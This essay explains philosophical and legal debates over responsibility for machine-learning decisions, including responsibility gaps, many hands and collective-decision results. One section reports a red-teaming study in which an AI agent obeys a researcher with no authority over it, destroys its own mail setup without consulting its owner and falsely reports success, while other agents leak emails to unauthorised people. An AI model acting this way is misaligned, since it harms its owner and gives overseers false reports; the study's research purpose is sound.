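# Trust and Responsibility for Machine-Learning Decisions

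## What does it mean to be responsible for a machine's decision?

Responsibility for machine-learning decisions is a topic in moral philosophy, law and engineering. It concerns who should answer for a harm when a computer system that learned its task from examples contributed to the decision that led to it. Such systems already sort job applicants, score defendants for judges and mark suspicious spots on medical scans. Their users usually see the result but little of the calculation that produced it.

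IBM staff warned in a 1979 presentation that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and concluded that a computer must never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls the warning in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Goetze points out that a loan applicant turned down by a human adviser can ask for reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor, while a computer takes in only the kinds of information its designers provided for. With older software, somebody had at least written the rule, but engineers give a machine-learning system a goal without spelling out the steps towards it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems "under-specified". This leads to the fear of a responsibility gap, a case in which someone seems to deserve to be held responsible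 for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

### A hospital and its figures

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to flag possible lung cancer on 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. The model flags 98% of the cancers and clears 90% of the patients without cancer.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| No cancer | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
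| Total | 1,088 | 8,912 | 10,000 |

So the model misses about 2 cancers and falsely flags about 990 healthy people. Only 9% of its flags point to a real cancer, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1 and even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. The low percentage therefore doesn't mean the model is broken. The company that built the model can work out these totals beforehand by testing it on scans whose outcome doctors already know, but it can't tell which patients will be missed or falsely flagged.

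That company is the developer, which includes both the organisation and the people in it who build and train a model. The hospital is the deployer, which puts the model into use. The user is the radiologist who reads a scan with the model's output beside it, and the affected person is the patient, who had no say in how the model was built, deployed or used. One organisation can have two of these roles, as when a hospital trains its own model. Porter and colleagues also count the AI system itself among the actors in such a case. They accept that it can cause things and have tasks, but they argue that it has no moral duties, because it cannot choose to act differently, and no legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person.

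### How the network comes by its rules

A programmer could try to write the flagging rule by hand, for example by flagging any spot above a certain width unless its edges are smooth. In deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, nobody writes such a rule. *Assessing deep learning* (Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2023) explains the procedure with images of skin, and it also applies to images of lungs.

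The developer first collects many images and labels each with the right answer, cancer or no cancer. The network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the brightness of every pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by certain weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on whether the sum is high enough. Later layers do the same until the last one produces a score for cancer. The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. A training program compares each score with the label, measures the error with a formula the developer has chosen (the objective), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developer then tests the finished network on scans not used in training.

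The threshold, the score above which the system flags a scan, is also a choice. With a lower threshold, the hospital misses fewer cancers but alarms more than 990 healthy people, and raising it has the opposite effect. People decide how to balance these harms, whose scans go into the training data, and how heavily the objective counts a missed cancer.

Engineers do not decide which features of a scan will determine the score. Nobody even needs to know the true relation between image and diagnosis, as Segessenmann and colleagues note, provided there are enough examples. This can go wrong in ways that no one intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a network that learns to tell wolves from huskies using pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns. It may sort by the snow and so mistake a wolf in a town for a husky. No engineer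 told the network to look for snow, but engineers did choose the pictures.

### Senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" means different things when we say that a drought is responsible for a famine and that a captain is responsible for a crew (both examples are from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012). Most attempts to distinguish the senses of the word go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Seven senses matter for machine decisions.

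| Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of what happened | The model's "clear" result helped to delay a patient's diagnosis. |
| Role responsibility | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | The radiologist has to report on every scan on the day's list. |
| Attributability | Having done something that expresses one's own values or judgement | A manager ends second readings because speed matters more to her than missed cancers. |
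| Answerability | Owing others the reasons for what one did, whether or not one is to blame | The hospital owes a patient an account of why it relied on the model. |
| Accountability | Being open to blame, sanction or praise for what one did | Colleagues rebuke a radiologist who signed reports without opening the scans. |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, which can exist without moral fault | A court orders the developer to compensate a patient although its engineers took every reasonable care. |
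| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to see that something goes well in future | The developer has to retest the model when the hospital changes its scanners. |

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to incur. Porter and colleagues adopt a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Suppose a model clears the scan of a patient who has cancer, the hospital's rule is that cleared scans get no second look, and the patient has no symptoms that would send her back to a doctor. If these conditions together are enough to delay her diagnosis, but would not be enough without the hospital's rule, then the rule is a cause. The model's output is a cause for the same reason.

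Knowing what caused a harm does not settle whose fault it was. Tognazzini (2013) observes in *Responsibility* that a guest who knocks over a vase at a party has caused the breakage, but a host who asks who is responsible wants more than a causal explanation. The host wants to know whom to blame, and perhaps who should pay for the vase.

Attributability and accountability are harder to separate. The philosopher Gary Watson, who drew the distinction, discusses a vicious criminal who was abused as a child. The man's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses what he stands for. Yet people who learn his history may doubt that it is fair to blame him fully, since they might have turned out no better. The hospital manager could be in a milder version of this position if she cares more about speed than missed cancers because years under superiors who punished every delay taught her to.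 Some philosophers reject Watson's distinction and hold that if an act reflects a person's judgement, that is enough for others to blame them for it. Their critics reply that this makes blame too similar to merely judging someone's conduct to be bad.

Writers also use these labels differently. Marina Oshana, for example, uses "accountability" to mean being the sort of person who ought to explain the intentions and beliefs behind an act, which is close to what the table calls answerability. The distinction between accountability and answerability is worth keeping for machine decisions, because a hospital can owe a patient its reasons even when nobody did anything wrong.

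### Resentment and gratitude

Much recent work on what it means to hold someone responsible starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). Strawson observes that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent them in the same way. Similarly, you feel grateful to people who meant to do you good, and much less so to those whose plans happened to benefit you. Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes and thinks they reflect a demand that other people show us some degree of goodwill. To hold a person responsible is to make that demand of them, and so to be ready to resent or thank them.

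Two kinds of plea can soften resentment. The first, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", suggests that the injury showed no lack of regard, though we can still demand regard from the person who caused it. The second, such as "he's only a child", removes that demand. Watson later called the first kind excuses and the second exemptions. A radiologist who never received a scan because of a network failure has an excuse. The neural network, if it fits this scheme at all, is presumably exempt, since most philosophers deny that it is a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible.

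Strawson was arguing partly against a more practical theory, which Moritz Schlick set out in 1930. Schlick held that the people responsible are those whose punishment or reward would change future conduct. On that view, a developer might be the right person to blame simply because pressure on developers produces better models. Critics object that blame is a response to what a particular person did, and that a theory based only on effects could sometimes justify blaming the innocent.

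Strawson's own account also has a weakness. If responsibility depends only on how a community reacts, it is hard to see how the community could ever blame the wrong person. Tognazzini reports that most of Strawson's followers therefore amend his account to say that a responsible person is an *appropriate* target of resentment or gratitude. This matters when machines are involved because patients may well be angry with whoever is nearest.

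### Control and knowledge

Resentment is appropriate when an act meets two conditions, and the excuses "he was pushed" and "he didn't know" each deny one of them. Both conditions are much older than Strawson. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an act as involuntary when it happens under compulsion or owing to ignorance. A man carried off by the wind contributes nothing to where he goes, and a man who sets off a catapult when he only wants to show how it works doesn't know what he is doing. A voluntary act originates in an agent who is aware of the circumstances. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces Hart's view of responsibility back to the same idea.

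Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for what happened if, and only if, they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking. These two requirements are now called the control condition and the knowledge condition.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the most influential modern account of control. It builds on a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Jones is considering an action. Black wants him to go through with it and will interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones doesn't waver, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted for his own reasons. (Critics doubt that the story can rule out every alternative without assuming determinism, which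 is what's in dispute.) Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires only "guidance control", which means that the process that led to the action is the person's own and responds to reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. A hypnotised person lacks guidance control because they would act the same way whatever reasons there were. A radiologist has it if she reads the scan, agrees with the model and signs, even if her software would have blocked any disagreement.

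The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a case in a gym. John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless it was his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance is no excuse, or at least not a complete one. Aristotle made the same point, citing the doubled penalties for people who did wrong while drunk. A hospital manager who buys the model and never opens the test report is in much the same position as John would be if he had thrown away the booklet.

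Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. Some require a belief about the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The usual standard is what the person could reasonably have foreseen. According to Carolina Sartorio's principle about outcomes, someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the knowledge condition holds.

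In the hospital case, the developer chose the threshold, which was among the causes of the two missed cancers. The developer expected the network to miss about two cancers in every 10,000 scans, so it foresaw both the kind and the amount of harm. Not knowing which patients would be harmed seems a weak excuse. But nobody directed the network's output on either scan, and perhaps nobody can explain why it missed those two tumours when it found 98 others. The disagreement about responsibility for machines' decisions starts with whether this lack of control and knowledge matters.

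Someone can also be responsible for a decision without being to blame for it. Suppose that radiologists working alone would have missed ten of the hundred cancers (another invented figure). Releasing the model may then have been right, and the developer could owe the two patients an explanation without deserving their resentment.

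## Why might nobody be responsible?

In 2004, Matthias claimed in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines increasingly do things for which we cannot justly hold anybody responsible. Philosophers have disagreed since then about whether anyone is responsible for such a machine's mistakes.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do in normal use.
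3. A learning machine breaks this transfer, because it changes with experience and no manual can set out its behaviour beforehand.
4. Some of what the machine does is therefore outside the control of both maker and operator.
5. So neither of them is responsible for it.

Matthias takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza but sets stricter conditions. In his version, a responsible person must know the relevant facts, decide freely and have other actions to choose from.

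The "manual" can be common knowledge rather than a booklet. Everybody knows roughly what a candle does, so people who burn down their house while using one normally are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

Matthias thinks that some losses are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and the rover falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician or anyone else, and society would bear the loss. He thinks learning machines make such cases more common and extend them to harms for which we believe justice requires someone to be held responsible.

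### From coder to creator

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer never programmed the lifts to do this. They had adjusted their own settings while in use, and a system that learns this way will unavoidably make errors. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it can't use that proof to predict how long a particular passenger will wait on a given morning. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who sold such lifts without a proper warning might be responsible for selling them.

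In another example, close to the hospital's model, rural areas with no senior pathologist use a neural network to check microscope images of biopsies for lung cancer cells. Its builders made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm may cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't responsible, having done the best anyone could with a machine whose limits were clear from the start. An expert can't check each result either, because the machine is used where no expert is available.

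This example supports Matthias's argument less well than the lifts do. The builders chose how to balance the two kinds of error and knew roughly what would follow, so it is hard to say they lacked control. Matthias himself says that society has decided to use a risky technology because its benefits seem to outweigh the risks. That sounds more like a justified decision with victims, for which somebody could owe an explanation, than a harm nobody controlled.

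He explains the loss of control through the history of programming. The traditional programmer is a "coder" who writes every instruction, can look up any of them later and is to blame for every error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer may not know in what order the program will use the rules but can still read and correct them. A neural network contains a large table of weights instead of readable rules, so its programmer has to test it to work out what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program. Over these stages, he argues, the programmer gradually changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

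The maker may be able to measure how often the machine goes wrong, but that figure doesn't determine who is responsible for an error. Matthias writes in a footnote that there is no guarantee against errors even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance.

### Models that have stopped learning

Much of this assumes that the machine keeps learning while in use. Most of today's models don't, at least not in Matthias's sense. The developer trains them, fixes the weights and then releases them. The hospital's network gives a scan the same score on Friday as it gave on Monday, however many other scans it has processed in between. The lift example therefore doesn't apply to these models, and neither does the claim that control passes from the programmer to the machine's surroundings. If the developer later retrains the network on new scans, that is a new decision, and the developer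 can test the retrained network before releasing it.

The parts of Matthias's argument about neural networks in general fit today's systems better. Engineers still can't look up the rule for a diagnosis in the weights, and they learn what a network does largely by testing it. His point about supervision also holds wherever a model works too fast for people to follow or does a job for which no expert is available. AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps with little human approval, come closest to what he describes. An agent's weights may be fixed, but what it reads and does at one step affects what it does at the next, and its developer can't foresee every website or document it will come across.

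For the hospital's network, then, Matthias's argument depends mostly on the footnote about statistics. The developer can write something like a manual, which would state the model's error rates. Matthias has to hold that this gives the developer too little control to be responsible, because it doesn't cover the individual scan. He is right that we can't tell from an error rate who is at fault for a particular error. It is much less clear that responsibility ever required predicting the particular case, and many of his critics disagree with him about this.

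### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues by elimination for a responsibility gap. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has identified them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

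If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns and chooses for itself can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commanding officer for its choice. Officers who order artillery fire are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because they knew that some might, but a shell doesn't select its target. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could punish the machine, since punishment requires something that can suffer.

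Sparrow likens such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the people killed in it, which is the least we owe the enemy and their families. Matthias concludes instead that society can't do without learning machines and will have to adapt its morals and laws to them.

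Sparrow thinks that keeping a human in charge may not be enough to make someone responsible. A fighter pilot might give the order to fire while relying on a screen where an AI has sorted aircraft into friends and enemies. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside a model's output is in a somewhat similar position.

The argument also fits the hospital poorly because it applies only to machines that act for reasons of their own. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that we can't always predict it, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. The lung cancer model is unpredictable in this way. By his reasoning, the hospital that chose to use it, knowing its error rates, would be responsible for its misses, much as the officer is responsible for stray shells.

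### What counts as a gap?

Not every harm without a culprit is a responsibility gap, since a flood isn't one. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a precise definition. A gap exists if and only if a "merely minimal agent" does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent is one that can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what it does. Floods drop out because they don't act. Himmelreich admits in a note that the definition lets in animals. A fox that kills a neighbour's hens would create a gap, which makes him wonder whether gaps are always a moral problem. (He also denies that commanders lack control, a reply to Sparrow that comes up in the next section.)

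A network that scores a scan may not be acting in the required sense, but Himmelreich uses "decide" thinly enough for a driverless car to decide to stop at a red light, so perhaps it is. We then have to ask whether a radiologist who had cleared the same scan would have been responsible. If the tumour was plain to see, she probably would. If it was so faint that her most careful colleagues would have missed it too, she might owe the patient an explanation but would hardly deserve blame. So one of the model's two missed cancers could leave a gap in blame, while the other was bad luck.

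Other philosophers define a gap as a mismatch. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) argues that a gap exists when the leading theories let us assign less responsibility than we are firmly convinced somebody should bear. He builds on two conditions that Köhler and colleagues set out in 2018. First, it must seem fitting to hold somebody to account for something to a certain degree. Second, either nobody is a fitting candidate or the candidates are accountable to a different degree.

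This definition covers cases in which several people are a little at fault. Da Silva describes a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts couldn't identify any individual seriously enough at fault to deserve a penalty that seemed to fit the disaster. In the hospital, a manager who ended second readings might deserve mild criticism, which would seem far too little to a patient whose cancer had spread in the meantime.

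The definition's weakness is that it depends on our convictions about cases, which may be wrong. Da Silva requires these convictions to be robust and suggests that they should plausibly also be justified. A man who loses his house in a storm may long for someone to blame, but nobody thinks this creates a responsibility gap. We also need to ask whether a patient's anger at a missed tumour is justified.

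*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and misplaced control. The hospital could have either problem without the other. Its records might not show who changed the threshold, or they might show that a purchasing officer with no medical training changed it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also find a single concept too crude and distinguish four gaps.

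| Gap | What is missing | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's failure to flag one patient's tumour. |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A radiologist who relied on a flag can't tell the patient what on the scan suggested cancer. |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A health authority can't say how the private company it hired chose the threshold. |
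| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers look only at the share of cancers found, and nobody gives any thought to the 990 healthy people with false flags. |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for what most philosophers call answerability. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give practical reasons to care about the culpability gap: people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

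Da Silva doubts that the four gaps should share one name, because fixing one can leave another open. Software that explains the model's outputs might help the health authority answer citizens' questions and still leave nobody to blame for a missed tumour. That seems right, and it is a good reason to say which gap one means.

### Many hands

Large organisations had trouble assigning blame long before they used machine learning. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci show that AI adds more contributors. When a partly automated car crashes, those involved may include its driver, the manufacturer, a software supplier, a second supplier for the learning component, other drivers whose data went into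 that component, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

Suppose the hospital diagnoses the patient a year late because a contractor labelled a few training scans wrongly, an engineer set the threshold slightly too high, and a manager ended second readings of cleared scans. Suppose also that none of these actions would have harmed the patient without the others, and that each person reasonably expected somebody else to catch any errors.

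Investigators may not know who did what, and better records would help with that. Or they may know everything and find that the small faults add up to far less blame than the harm seems to call for. Only the second case is a gap on the mismatch definition. Da Silva also notes that many hands and gaps don't always occur together. Climate change is a standard case of many hands, but philosophers often discuss it as a problem about duties that nobody in particular has to fulfil. And a gap can arise with as few as three people.

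### A committee of three

The case comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and Da Silva retells it. In an employee-owned firm, a committee of three must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund new safety measures. The firm's rules allow the cut only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Suppose the issues are whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work and whether staff can bear the cut, and the members vote like this (the names and votes are invented).

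| | Serious danger? | Measures would work? | Cut bearable? | Supports the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each issue passes by two votes to one, so the rules impose a pay cut that all three members oppose. An employee who can't pay the rent because of it may want to blame someone. But Ana can say she thought the cut unbearable and voted accordingly, and Ben and Cleo can defend themselves similarly. None of them was careless or dishonest, and no machine was involved.

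Ana could have stopped the cut by voting that the danger wasn't serious, because that issue would then have failed by two votes to one. But she would have had to know how the others were going to vote, and to lie about what she believed. If Ben and Cleo had voted yes on every issue, her votes would have made no difference.

One could object that the members are responsible for using a bad voting rule. This is plausible if they chose the rule or could have changed it, and less so if they inherited it. Pettit argues that the firm itself can be responsible, as a group agent distinct from its members.

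A hospital could easily make the same mistake. If its committee votes separately on whether a model is accurate enough, whether the staff can handle the false flags, and whether the price is fair, the hospital may buy a model that every member would have rejected.

### Can a procedure leave no gaps?

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study when a procedure for making a yes-or-no decision leaves nobody responsible. They count a person as responsible for the outcome if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.

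One example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The president must authorise it, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the president doesn't order retaliation, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched. The president couldn't have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused to turn the key.

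Naumov and Tao prove that, if everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, it passes through a point at which one person can settle the matter either way. A dean who can say yes, say no or leave the decision to a committee is such a person. If she leaves it to the committee and a majority votes for a bad choice, no single member could have guaranteed a different result, but the dean could have.

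A hospital in which one radiologist has the last word on every scan passes this test, but that is less reassuring than it sounds because the definition is thin. It rests on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black was meant to undermine. It also doesn't yet account for what people know. In Naumov and Tao's example of two people drawing straws, Bob is free to take either straw but can't tell which is the long one, and we would hardly blame him for drawing the short one. They therefore also require that a person knew how to bring about the other outcome, which complicates the result. A radiologist looking at a nearly invisible tumour is more like Bob than like the dean, because she is free to give either diagnosis but may be unable to tell which is right.

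Even a strict order of decisions may leave a gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible in this sense. Jiang and Naumov also prove that, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, there is no efficient general method for checking whether a procedure has gaps.

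When a gap does appear, somebody may be responsible for the gap itself. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov imagine two factories beside a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A dumps its waste first, and then B does the same. B couldn't have saved the fish, because they were already doomed, and A couldn't have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped anyway. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. So A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that if a fixed number of parties each act once, in order, and each knows what the earlier ones did, somebody is always responsible at some level. The same reasoning can apply to the hospital manager. If she assigns nobody to check the scans that the model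 clears, she is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for a missed tumour, even though she may not be responsible for the miss itself.

### The impossibility theorem of 2026

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) present a broader result about groups of people and AI agents. They suppose we want to divide responsibility for each kind of outcome into shares, and they set out four axioms for doing so.

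- Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could predict the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes both humans and AI agents, so that each member's output eventually comes back to influence them. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. *L* is the lowest of these products. They argue that nobody in the loop can predict its joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − *L*. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's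 share of responsibility can exceed 1 − *L*, and people outside the loop get no share because they had no effect. With *n* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). Completeness fails if this maximum is less than 1, which happens when *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *L* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90%, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, oversight boards and audits help only if they make the AI agents less autonomous.

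Their own hospital example is far below the threshold. A diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. The products for the two models are 0.255 and 0.175, so *L* is 0.175 and the upper limit on the shares is 3 × 0.825, or nearly 250%. If the radiologists' reports don't feed back into the network that flags lung cancer, that network has no such loop and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

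Two of the axioms, attributability and non-vacuity, are close to common sense, but the foreseeability axiom is very strange. It implies that someone who knowingly exposes a stranger to a 1% risk of death can bear at most 1% of the responsibility if the stranger dies. It also lets people reduce their responsibility by staying ignorant. A manager who never opens the test report can predict less than one who studies it, so she gets a smaller share, although most people would blame her more.

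The axiom limits how much responsibility people can bear even where there is no AI. If two people each foresee a 1% chance of an accident, their shares can't add up to more than 2%. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that responsibility can be fully divided below the threshold avoids this only by assuming that the probabilities foreseen by everyone involved add up to at least 100%. For rare harms, they often won't. The chance that a given scan in our hospital contains a cancer that the model misses is 2 in 10,000. The chance of at least one such miss in 10,000 scans is about 86%, if the misses are independent. So how much responsibility the axiom permits depends on whether we consider one patient or the whole year.

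One step in the theorem is also doubtful. People can often foresee an outcome without knowing how a machine will reach it, because the outcome is likely anyway. An administrator may know that a ward will almost certainly run out of beds in January whatever the scheduling agents do. Computer tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups don't settle such doubts. As Tibebu and Shemtaga say, the tests show only that the model is consistent with itself, and nobody has yet measured these quantities in a working organisation.

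Completeness is questionable too, because responsibility isn't obviously a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If two surgeons agree to hide a fatal error, each may be fully to blame. Courts can also hold each defendant liable for all of a harm that several caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals.

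## Are developers and users responsible after all?

Several philosophers think the argument for a responsibility gap excuses developers and users too easily. Others accept that there may be gaps but doubt that they are new or harmful. Two cases help to test these replies. In the first, the hospital gets 990 false alarms because of a threshold that people chose, and the developer could predict that number. In the second, an AI agent makes a mistake that nobody seems to have expected.

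### The agent and the mailbox

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a command line. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she told it to delete the email.

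Ash had no tool for deleting an email. When Natalie kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm but never asked Chris. It then erased the mail setup on its own machine and reported success. The email was still in the mailbox at the provider, where Chris could see it. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates:

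- Natalie, who made the request
- the agent, which carried it out
- Chris, who hadn't restricted who could give it orders
- the developers of the framework, who gave it unrestricted access to the command line
- the company whose training produced a model that gives in to this kind of pressure.

They don't choose between them. Their account of the set-up complicates the fourth item, because it lists the unrestricted access as one of the research team's own choices. That choice was reasonable in an isolated test. But suppose the same thing happened to a small business, with a real stranger in Natalie's place, and the business permanently lost its customers' messages.

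### Carelessness and malice

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle on her own and sends it out without checking what could go wrong. She can't control it or predict exactly what it will do, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, because she should have looked for the risks and reduced them. She would be more to blame if she had known the danger was high, and even more so if she had wanted to hurt people. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.

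Defenders of the gap therefore face a dilemma. They can insist that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very hard to believe, or they can agree that it doesn't and identify the conduct it does excuse. That conduct would have to deserve blame when an ordinary machine causes the harm but not when an autonomous one does. Königs thinks that nobody has properly described such conduct, and that until somebody does, responsibility gaps remain "somewhat of a philosophical mirage". He doesn't say that every harm results from someone's carelessness, and he leaves open whether gaps exist.

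A defender could point to the sale of a machine whose seller can't say what it will do in an ordinary case. An engineer who sold a lift on those terms would be negligent. But no engineer can predict a neural network's behaviour much better than that, so the same ignorance may be blameless. Choosing the network was still careless, however, if a more predictable machine would have done nearly as well. The example therefore works only for machines that are worth having despite their unpredictability.

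The false alarms aren't a responsibility gap on Königs's definition, which requires that the machine's autonomy be the reason nobody is to blame. Any screening test with a cut-off, even a simple blood test, gives some healthy people a positive result. If the developer compared thresholds carefully, and the hospital made sure that a flag leads to another scan before anyone considers surgery, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the 990 alarms. But the developer and the hospital would then be blameless for the same reason as the makers of a blood test, which is that they took care and some false positives were unavoidable.

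In the business version of the mailbox case, the stranger looks reckless at best, because they approved the reset after the agent had called it "nuclear". How careless the owner was depends on what owners could have known. In another trial that Shapira and colleagues report, agents carried out most requests from people with no authority over them, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. An owner who sets up an agent the same way now has a weaker excuse than one who did so before anyone had published such results.

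### Does every candidate fail?

In *When something goes wrong*, Berber and Srećković (2023) offer one of the fullest defences of the gap. Like Königs, they set aside careless use, such as when a company never checks its system for bias or keeps using it after finding some. For the remaining cases, they consider four ways of allocating responsibility and find a serious problem with each.

| Who is responsible? | Berber and Srećković's objection |
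|---|---|
| Humans | They don't control how the model reaches its decisions and couldn't have foreseen or prevented many of its errors. |
| The machine | It lacks the consciousness and intentions that moral agency requires, and it is unclear what blaming it would mean in practice. |
| Both together | Nobody knows how to divide the responsibility, so the nearest human may become the default culprit, or the machine the default excuse. |
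| Nobody | We would have to treat the harm like storm damage, which is unacceptable when so much is at stake. |

Human decisions may be just as opaque as a machine-learning system's, since nobody can look inside a judge's head, but if a judge's decision is unfair, we know to hold the judge responsible. When judges use a machine-learning system, we no longer have this default answer. The system's developers may know little about courts, and the judges may know little about machine learning, so it's hard to say who should have foreseen the error.

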